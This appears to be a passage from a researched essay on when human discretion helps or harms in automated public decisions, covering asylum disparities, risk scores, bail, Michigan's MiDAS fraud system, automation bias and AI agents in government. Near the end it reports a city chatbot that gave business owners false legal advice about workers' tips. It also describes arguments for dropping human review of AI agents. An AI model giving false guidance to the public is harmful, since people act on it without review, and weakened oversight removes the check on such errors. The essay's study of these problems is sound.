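In the United States, a clerk assigns each asylum application at random to an officer or an immigration judge, so two judges in the same building who have each heard many applicants from one country should have seen about the same mix of strong and weak claims. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. Applicants' chances of success also varied widely with the judge's gender and previous job.

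If the two Miami judges saw the same mix of cases, at least 83 of every 100 Colombians would have won before one and lost before the other. At least one judge must then have been wrong in more than 40 of those 100 cases, though these figures do not show which. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found from later court records that which judge heard a case had come to matter more. Pressure to clear cases may be a cause, since disparities have grown in other administrative courts whose managers wanted to cut a backlog, but the evidence doesn't establish this for the immigration courts. Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions* reports that in the 2020 financial year the New York asylum office accepted 11% of Venezuelans, against a national average of 30%. That comparison is weaker, because different offices may get different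 kinds of applicants.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for judges. A quota would bring the two Miami judges' totals closer together without helping either judge pick out the right applicants. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* summarises a reply by the immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky, who also warned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency may have to be accepted.

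Asylum decisions often depend on whether officials believe someone's story, so perhaps disagreement is to be expected. But staff also make mistakes with unemployment benefit, which is more routine. Compton, Young and colleagues studied claims in 53 American unemployment programmes from 2002 to 2018 in *Administrative Errors and Race* (2023). Non-white claimants were more likely than white claimants to be underpaid because of an agency's error. In every racial group, claimants who dealt with an automated system were less likely to suffer an error than those who dealt with staff face to face, although some of the racial disparities remained. Wenger and Wilkins (2009) found that agencies made fewer errors in unemployed women's claims when people could file through an automated telephone system.

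Much the same team (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) got a less encouraging result in *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, which counted errors by state instead of by claimant. They used audits in which each state reinvestigates every step of a random sample of claims. The agency was at least partly responsible for a payment error in 7.34% of the audited claims. The team scored each state's law by how many of five complicating rules it had, such as extra money for dependants or a reduced benefit for people who had left their jobs voluntarily. Electronic filing made no detectable difference to errors where the rules were simple, but where they were complex, the predicted error rate was about 2.5 times as high with heavy use of electronic filing as with little or none.

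The software may have applied complex law wrongly. States with a lot of electronic filing may also have had fewer or less experienced staff, which the study could not rule out. And electronic filing only means that people applied online, so a person may still have decided the claim. The two studies are compatible if automated contact prevents some of the mistakes and prejudice that arise in conversation, but badly designed software adds its own errors, mostly where the law is complicated.

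### A rule against a caseworker

A small model helps show when the caseworker's errors matter more than the rule's. Suppose an agency gives everyone in a group the same weekly hours of home care, set at the group's average need. Needs vary around that average with variance s², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The agency could instead let a caseworker estimate each person's need. Her estimates have a constant bias of b hours, because she is always a little generous or a little strict, and a random error with variance t².

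Under squared loss, a mistake of four hours counts as four times as bad as a mistake of two. The rule misses each person by the distance between their need and the average, so its average loss is s². The caseworker misses by her bias plus her random error. The random error averages zero, so when the sum is squared the cross term drops out, and her average loss is b² + t². Her judgement is better than the rule when

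s² > b² + t².

With s = 4, t = 3 and b = 2, the rule's loss is 16 and the caseworker's is 4 + 9 = 13, so the agency should let her decide. If her bias is 3 hours instead of 2, her loss rises to 9 + 9 = 18 and the rule is better, even though she knows just as much about her clients as before.

An office can have this problem even if its average award is right. If half of its caseworkers give three hours too many and half give three too few, an audit of the averages would find nothing wrong. But each caseworker still loses 18, and clients would be better off with the rule. The spread among asylum judges could conceal the same problem.

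The rule can also improve. If the agency sorts people into levels that account for half of the variation in need, s² falls from 16 to 8, and even the caseworker who loses only 13 now does worse than the rule. This is the best argument for algorithms that use a lot of information, and it gives some support to the Australian health department's claim that its care algorithm distributes money more fairly.

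However, the model assumes that the rule is right on average, and real rules may be biased too. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff, 2023) found that differences between states' rules created an 8.4% gap between the benefits Black and white claimants were entitled to, after allowing for their work histories. This gap would exist even if every official treated claimants fairly. In the model, a rule that is off by two hours for some group loses 16 + 4 = 20 on that group, and the caseworker with a bias of 3 becomes the better choice again.

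### Why a limited override can beat both

The agency can use both the rule and the caseworker's judgement by applying the rule unless she thinks it is badly wrong. A small disagreement between her and the rule often comes from her own error, while a large one is more likely to mean that the client is unusual.

Suppose that of 100 people, 84 need 20 hours a week, eight need 30 and eight need 10. The average is 20 and s is again 4. The caseworker gets half of each group right and overestimates the other half by six hours, which gives her a bias of 3 and a random error of 3, the combination that did worse than the rule. If she departs from 20 hours only when her estimate differs from it by more than seven, she leaves the 84 ordinary clients at 20, because her highest estimate for them is 26. She raises the hours of all eight people who need 30, though four of them get 36. She cuts the hours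 of four of the people who need 10 but leaves the other four at 20, because she thinks they need 16.

| Who decides | Average squared loss |
| --- | --- |
| The rule gives everyone 20 hours | 16 |
| The caseworker's estimate always applies | 18 |
| The caseworker overrides only gaps of more than seven hours | 5.4 |

The example favours a limited override because nearly everyone is typical and the exceptions are far from the average. If needs and errors both follow bell curves, the benefit almost disappears. With a bias of 3, the best threshold is about 12 hours, and it lowers the loss only from 16 to 15.8. With a bias of 2, no threshold of this kind beats letting her decide every case. So an agency needs to know how its clients' needs are distributed to estimate how much a limited override would help.

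Squared loss leaves out things people care about. A claimant may want somebody to listen to her even if the decision is the same. If an Act requires a delegate to consider each case, applying a rule instead is unlawful even if the rule gets more cases right. The model also averages over people, so it does not measure whether many of them suffer the same error at once, as people with cerebral palsy did in Arkansas.

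### Child-protection staff and wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether real officials override risk scores in the right cases. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, for the risk that a child would later be taken from home or reported again. For some time the system misread some of the records, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

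Staff did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The highest-risk reports carried a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of the flagged reports, but only 57% of those that the fault had flagged by mistake. Lower down the scale, they were worse at spotting scores that were too high.

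The staff had advantages that other officials may lack. They heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. More importantly, the researchers judged the staff against the score that the algorithm would have given with the right data. The results therefore show that people can catch bad inputs, but not that they predict harm better than a properly working algorithm.

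Later outcomes give this some support. When a social worker visited the families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the score had understated, compared with 15% of the others. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that racial and economic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. However, introducing the tool had not changed the disparities in the staff's decisions.

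*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score, which is much stronger evidence about children's welfare. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 children, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it. Linked hospital records showed that visits for injuries fell by six percentage points, or 29%, where the teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

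The teams' notes suggest that the benefit arose because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history, so they paid more attention to what the caller had just reported and to who had custody. It did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly half or more. None of these changes was statistically significant alone, but together they were very unlikely to be due to chance.

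This trial tested the effect of giving staff an algorithm's score. The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of children, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate the best result it could have achieved without staff. The teams compared well with that estimate, but it is imprecise. It is reasonable to conclude that the score helped the staff, but it is less certain how much the staff improved on the algorithm.

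### Judges who overrule a risk score

In careful tests, human discretion has done worst in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied an American city where judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges' only legal aim was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. An algorithm recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

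A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so comparing raw rates would make strict judges look better. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 70 with the lowest scores. Some of those 70 were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases almost at random, and other judges had released similar defendants, so the researchers could estimate how those in jail would have behaved.

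On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants whose records looked similar, but they used information outside those records differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by around 12 percentage points within two work periods, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The two groups did not differ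 in experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

More public scrutiny does not necessarily improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their old habits. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, since a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if it goes wrong. Overrides therefore depend partly on how exposed to blame officials feel,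 which has little to do with how much they know.

The bail and child-protection results are compatible because hotline staff were catching faulty data, while the judges were mostly disagreeing with a score that had worked as intended. The social workers also decided in teams, unlike judges, who decide alone. Working in teams may filter out some individual quirks, although nobody has tested this by comparing the two settings directly.

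Bail is also unusually suited to an algorithm, because the law names one outcome and the court can record it. An algorithm can outperform a judge here without being very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose scores on a standard measure ran from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its explanation is close to the model above. An algorithm uses only recorded facts. A judge also has private cues, such as signs of remorse, but they are mixed with noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. Private cues reduce the judge's error only if she can tell them from the noise. The paper concludes that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help.

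### Saving overrides for the right cases

Officials can rarely override automated decisions as often as they like. A supervisor may object, or there may be no room for the extra clients. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited stock that a caseworker must spread over a period. In their model, she does best to use an override only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later. That value falls as the period runs out and is lower when she has many overrides left.

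Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to go. An override gains nothing in half of all cases. If it gains six points in each of the others, the next case is worth three points on average, so she should use the override on the first case where it helps. Now suppose it gains two points in 40% of cases and 22 points in 10%. The average is still three, so she should wait if the override would gain only two points on the first case. Multiplying all the gains by ten would change neither decision, because the choice depends on whether the gains in a few cases are much larger than in the rest.

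The researchers compared this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 household characteristics, and counted departures from its predictions as overrides. The odds that a caseworker sent someone to a shelter against the usual pattern were about 5% lower for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

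This looks like rationing, but it is weak support for the model in particular. Nobody gave the caseworkers a fixed number of overrides, and families who had waited over the weekend may have been in worse trouble by Monday. The records don't show whether the overrides helped, but they do show that the number of overrides can change with the number of free beds, which makes it a poor guide to how well a rule fits. If an agency discourages overrides, its staff may accept many moderately wrong results so that they can object to a terrible one.

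### Which decisions need a person

If the law fixes the answer and reliable records contain every relevant fact, as with a simple unemployment claim, a caseworker can only introduce errors. Software should decide these cases, and the agency should put its effort into simplifying the law or testing the code. This no longer applies when a record is missing or wrong. The Allegheny staff could correct for bad data because they could open the original files. Before Robodebt, officers did something similar when they asked employers for payslips.

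People tend to underestimate how hard it is to make predictions about large numbers of similar cases. Where an agency eventually learns the outcome, as in bail, it should probably start from the algorithm's recommendation and find out which officials improve on it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits all judges, because the best judges improve on the algorithm when they override it, while most of the others make decisions worse. An agency could give more discretion to staff whose past overrides turned out well, though it would need many cases to tell skill from luck.

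In hardship cases, no later event shows how much of a debt should have been waived, and in asylum cases the government rarely learns what would have happened to someone it sent away. A fixed rule also cannot settle whether a person is telling the truth, so people have to make these decisions. But the Miami figures are a good reason not to leave each decision to one person. Having a second official decide a sample of files without knowing the first one's answer would at least show how much they disagree.

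Assessments of need fall between these cases. Most people may be near enough to the standard level for the rule to do well, and those far from it gain most from an override. Australia's health department could estimate much of what the model requires by sending two assessors separately to the same few hundred people. If each assessor's random error has a variance of 9, the difference between their answers should have a variance of 18. A consistent gap between them would show that at least one is biased. Agreement would not show that both are unbiased, because two assessors with the same training can make the same mistake. To detect a shared mistake, the department would have to check some months later whether people were managing on the care they got.

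## When a human check is real

An agency can have a person look at the software's result before it takes effect. That person may be deciding the case or only approving it. An official who decides starts from the evidence and reaches her own view, treating the software's answer as one more piece of information, while one who approves starts from the answer and looks for a reason to stop it. Both may press the same button, but they catch different mistakes. Someone approving a list of debts will probably notice one for US$4 million against a shop assistant, but is unlikely to notice one for US$2,000 based on wages from the wrong months, because nothing about it looks odd.

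### What the reviewer needs

To change the results that should be changed, a reviewer needs the legal authority to overrule the software, information beyond its output, time to use that information, and no penalty for disagreeing. An agency can appear to meet all four conditions without meeting them.

Suppose a reviewer cannot replace a benefit calculation but can send it back to be rerun. If a payslip was missing the first time, the new result may be right. If the rule itself is wrong, the software will produce the same figure, and she can delay that result but cannot overrule it. Australia's aged care delegates are in much the same position, since they can have a wrong answer corrected but cannot change the level that follows from accurate answers.

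A thick file may also contain less information than it seems to. If software has averaged someone's wages, an officer who reads the whole record may find that the figures agree only because they all came from the same employer's report. To check the result, she needs a source that could contradict it, such as a payslip or a conversation with the claimant.

Suppose an officer may override any result but must clear a case every two minutes, or 225 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, including a telephone call, and approving a case at a glance takes 30 seconds, she can check 17 cases properly and wave through the other 208. If she picks the 17 at random, she will examine about 8% of the mistakes. She will do better if the bad cases have something visible in common, so her review can still be useful, but the agency can't honestly claim that a person checked all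 225 cases.

Even without threats, managers can discourage disagreement by making it more work than approval. If an approval takes one click and an override takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, a tired officer will approve more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Requiring written reasons does discourage careless overrides, so an agency should keep the requirement, but it could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others made reviewers less likely to follow a system uncritically.

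### How Michigan's computer inferred fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for benefit fraud. The system cost US$52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). In a later lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged them, then generated a questionnaire, used logic trees (branching sequences of fixed rules) to determine whether the claimant had committed fraud, and started collecting the money.

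Many of the discrepancies came from averaging, the method Robodebt later used. Michigan employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly, so the system could attribute wages to weeks when a claimant had earned nothing.

Even a real discrepancy is not fraud unless the claimant meant to deceive the agency. MiDAS inferred intent from the questionnaire, according to midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of a 2019 appeal ruling. The questions were multiple choice and did not explain why the system had flagged the claim. If the claimant selected any affirmative answer or did not reply, the system recorded fraud, and no person reviewed the finding. Someone who had found a job and stopped checking messages from the agency could therefore be recorded as having committed fraud without knowing that the agency had sent any questions.

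A fraud finding ended the claimant's benefits at once and added a penalty of four times the disputed amount. Someone wrongly accused of fraudulently collecting US$300 a week for eight weeks would have to repay US$2,400 and pay a US$9,600 penalty. The agency could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds, often without verifying that they knew about the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that state auditors told it to explain its accusations better. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

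Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget. It also reported that a partial review had found 93% of automatic fraud findings wrong. People still quote that figure, but the completed review found a lower rate.

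### What a person added, and why it was not enough

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the earlier ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
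| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer program, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was much lower when an investigator had handled the accusation (44% rather than 85%), but the agency still had to withdraw about 9,900 of these accusations. The difference does not reliably measure what the investigators contributed, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and may have sent them the ones in which fraud was more likely.

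The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count covering 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. The reversal rate was 47.5%, and in 72% of the reversals the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Averaging accounted for reversals in about 34 of every 100 cases reviewed, and all other reasons for about 13. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Until then, even a conscientious investigator who followed it would have agreed with the computer, because both were relying on the same figure.

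Another 15% of the reversals came after reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. Often, a phone call would have been enough to get the missing information. The review did not measure whether investigators were also short of time or reluctant to disagree with the system, but averaging alone would have been enough to mislead them.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The final review found that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also reversed findings based on averaging whenever the employer would not supply weekly figures, which probably cleared some people who had hidden their wages. Reversal was the right response to an accusation the agency could not prove, but the 85% and 44% figures therefore measure how many accusations were unsupported, not how many people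 were innocent.

The agency began refunding US$20.8 million. Claimants had also sued it in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, over money it had wrongly collected. A 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court reduced the number who could be paid, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The case settled for US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, or roughly US$6,700 each before any legal fees. The judge called the settlement "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent within the Supreme Court's limits, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud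 Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The agency had first estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people.

### Experiments on reviewers

Michigan's investigators were following agency practice. Psychologists have studied a different problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

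Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to another person. Participants evaluated teachers after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. The algorithm's prediction was no more persuasive than the expert's, so the experiment found no automation bias in this sense, though people may still have trusted both too much.

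A second experiment reproduced this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Such a reviewer corrects mistakes for some groups but not others, so adding her to a system that treats groups equally could make its decisions discriminatory. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but it is unclear how long that effect lasts.

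Results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and given them jobs they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing realistic work. Officials may therefore be better reviewers than the most pessimistic experiments suggest.

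The newest evidence on caseworkers is less reassuring. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules and was asked not to look anything up. A randomly chosen 94 saw a suggested answer from a chatbot with every question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance so that between 0 and 21 of the 45 were wrong.

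Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions got 70% of the answers right on average, compared with 49% for those who did not. But the caseworkers were a poor check on the chatbot. Those whose suggestions were 80% to 93% accurate got only 73% right, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. They must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

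Wrong suggestions also led caseworkers to abandon answers they knew. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of them could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers could not tell whether they had a good chatbot or a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The experiment shows how well people catch errors when they have authority to disagree with an answer but nothing to check it against. At work, caseworkers could have opened the policy manual, so the experiment probably understates how many errors they would catch there.

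Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied eight adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Working on real past cases in which someone had quit a job, the adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for the claimant or the employer, with AI drafts in some weeks and without in others. Members of the agency's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing which had involved AI drafts. The drafts made no detectable difference to average quality and saved an insignificant four seconds a case. All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool useful, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that it worked. The tool clearly improved the questions of the two adjudicators who said it often found topics they would have missed. Without it, their questions had been worse than their colleagues'.

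The trial also gives some indication of how much time matters. The quality team compared questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent in the same cases. It preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog to clear, but they also knew researchers were watching, and the agency had not picked them at random. Any of these could explain the improvement. If the cause was the lack of a backlog, the agency could have got better questions by hiring more staff, without AI.

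### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Many called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it. The policies commonly expected reviewers to be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these safeguards to protect people. Reviewers with the power to override often use it badly, explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

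He gives a structural reason for this. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own, especially if the reasons for it are unclear. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had this trouble with the better chatbots.

Green's more serious objection is that requiring oversight can make things worse. Lawmakers who would never let a flawed algorithm decide alone may accept it if promised that a person will check its decisions. If the check does not work, the public has the flawed algorithm and less scrutiny of it. Agencies can also promote an algorithm and later play down its role. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for allocating help to job seekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised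 it.

The person who signed off may then take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of an automated system can protect the system and its owners by absorbing the blame, even though she had little control over what it did.

Green describes such a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detective should have investigated properly. But the chief chose to give detectives a tool that was nearly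 always wrong, a decision no detective had the authority to make.

### Whether better design answers the objection

Some of the failures in these experiments have remedies. People are less likely to follow a system's answer uncritically if they are asked to decide before seeing it, and Green himself calls this promising. They then make the decision themselves, at least briefly, instead of only approving one, but they have to do the full work, so the system saves them little time. The findings on explanations are less contradictory than they look. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An officer can see the mistake if the explanation shows a dated payslip beside the disputed weeks, but she has nothing to check if it only says that the claimant scored 0.83 for fraud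 risk.

Field evidence also shows that officials can catch errors when they have independent information, as Allegheny County's child-protection staff did with faulty risk scores. Schmitz and Bryson argue that responsibility disappears from an agency because of how people design the technology and the institution, not because AI makes this inevitable. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that a system works correctly.

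This is a good answer to the claim that people cannot review algorithms, but it only partly answers Green's worry about legitimacy. Careful reviewers can stop individual wrong results, but somebody still has to ask whether the agency should be using the system. In Michigan, a proper check would have meant getting weekly wage figures for every flagged claim. Even at two hours each, the 62,784 cases would have taken about 74 staff-years, spread over nearly two years. That staff time would have cost a substantial amount, though probably less than the US$52 million the state paid for MiDAS.

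Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the planned human check works, and wait for public review and approval. Michigan could have gathered that evidence cheaply by asking employers for weekly wages in a few hundred flagged cases before launch. Before accusing anyone of fraud, it would have known how many of the discrepancies came from averaging.

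## How AI agents use discretion, and whether the lesson carries over

Unlike the software behind Robodebt, an AI agent can interpret a rule afresh in each case. Whether the lesson about discretion still applies depends partly on whether the agency uses the agent to answer the public's questions, prepare cases for officials, recommend outcomes or decide cases.

### What governments use them for

Governments use AI most visibly to answer the public's questions. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked a chatbot 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the British government has also chosen the AI company Anthropic to build an agent that will give job seekers guidance on work,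 training and government support. Using the agent will be optional, and the government expected a pilot later in 2026, according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*.

A chatbot that only answers questions can still do harm. A claimant who reads that she doesn't qualify may never apply, so there is no decision to review. Rystrøm and colleagues describe MyCity, a New York City chatbot for business owners, which wrongly said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

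Governments also commonly use AI to prepare cases. Pilot projects in the Government Digital Service's *Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars* support planning decisions, tax compliance, probation casework and hospital discharges. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 20 of 36 member countries used generative AI to help officials with tasks such as drafting and searching, and 15 used it to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. The figures cover 2023 and 2024, so they probably understate current use. The OECD found that governments mostly avoided fully automated decisions, but a summary can affect a decision without recommending anything. If it leaves out the line in which a debtor mentions a violent partner, the delegate will decide on her waiver without knowing about him.

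It is harder to tell how often AI systems recommend outcomes, because agencies describe their own systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI of every kind in American agencies' 2025 inventories. About half had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning the output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not class as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be true, but an agency could give the same reason where an official approves hundreds of suggestions a day at a glance.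 More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information.

AI agents that complete cases on their own mostly handle those that require no discretion. *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, presents Diia.AI, the assistant in the government's app, as part of an "agent-based state". By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used Diia.AI and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. It started with income certificates, and the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* also lists residency certificates and the payment of traffic fines. Kansas decides some unemployment claims automatically and leaves those that need judgement to staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt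 Work* (2026), though software can do this without a language model.

Staff shortages may push agencies to rely less on human oversight. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to have as few privileges as possible, do the work and report back. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that people should stay in the loop.

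### How an open instruction becomes a decision

Suppose an official tells an agent to "review this waiver request". The language model produces a first step, such as opening the debtor's file. Software carries it out and returns the contents, which the model uses to produce the next step. This repeats until the model produces a result or reaches a limit. The model has to decide which records to open, whether to ask for a bank statement, what counts as "special circumstances" and when there is enough evidence. Its choices depend largely on how a company trained it and how someone at the agency worded the instructions.

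Whoever writes an agent's instructions therefore gains some of the caseworkers' discretion. A contractor who adds "be alert to fraud" could make the agent stricter in thousands of cases without changing any rule, even though the contractor may have no legal power to decide any case.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, call this "artificial discretion", a name they take from Young, Bullock and Lecy, who argued that researchers should evaluate it on its own terms. Kozachek and Srivastava also cite Alkhatib and Bernstein, who traced the failures of algorithms to cases that a policy had not anticipated. Suppose the rules excuse missing an appointment because of illness or a transport strike, but don't mention a job centre that moved without notice. A caseworker might ask a colleague, and a conventional program would record no excuse. An agent will probably produce a sensible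 answer, but it will read like any other answer, so people may not notice the gap in the rules.

Guidance for staff has not kept up with their use of these systems. In a survey of British public-service professionals that Kozachek and Srivastava cite, 45% said people in their area of work used generative AI, but only 32% reported clear guidance on it.

### What ten models did with open instructions

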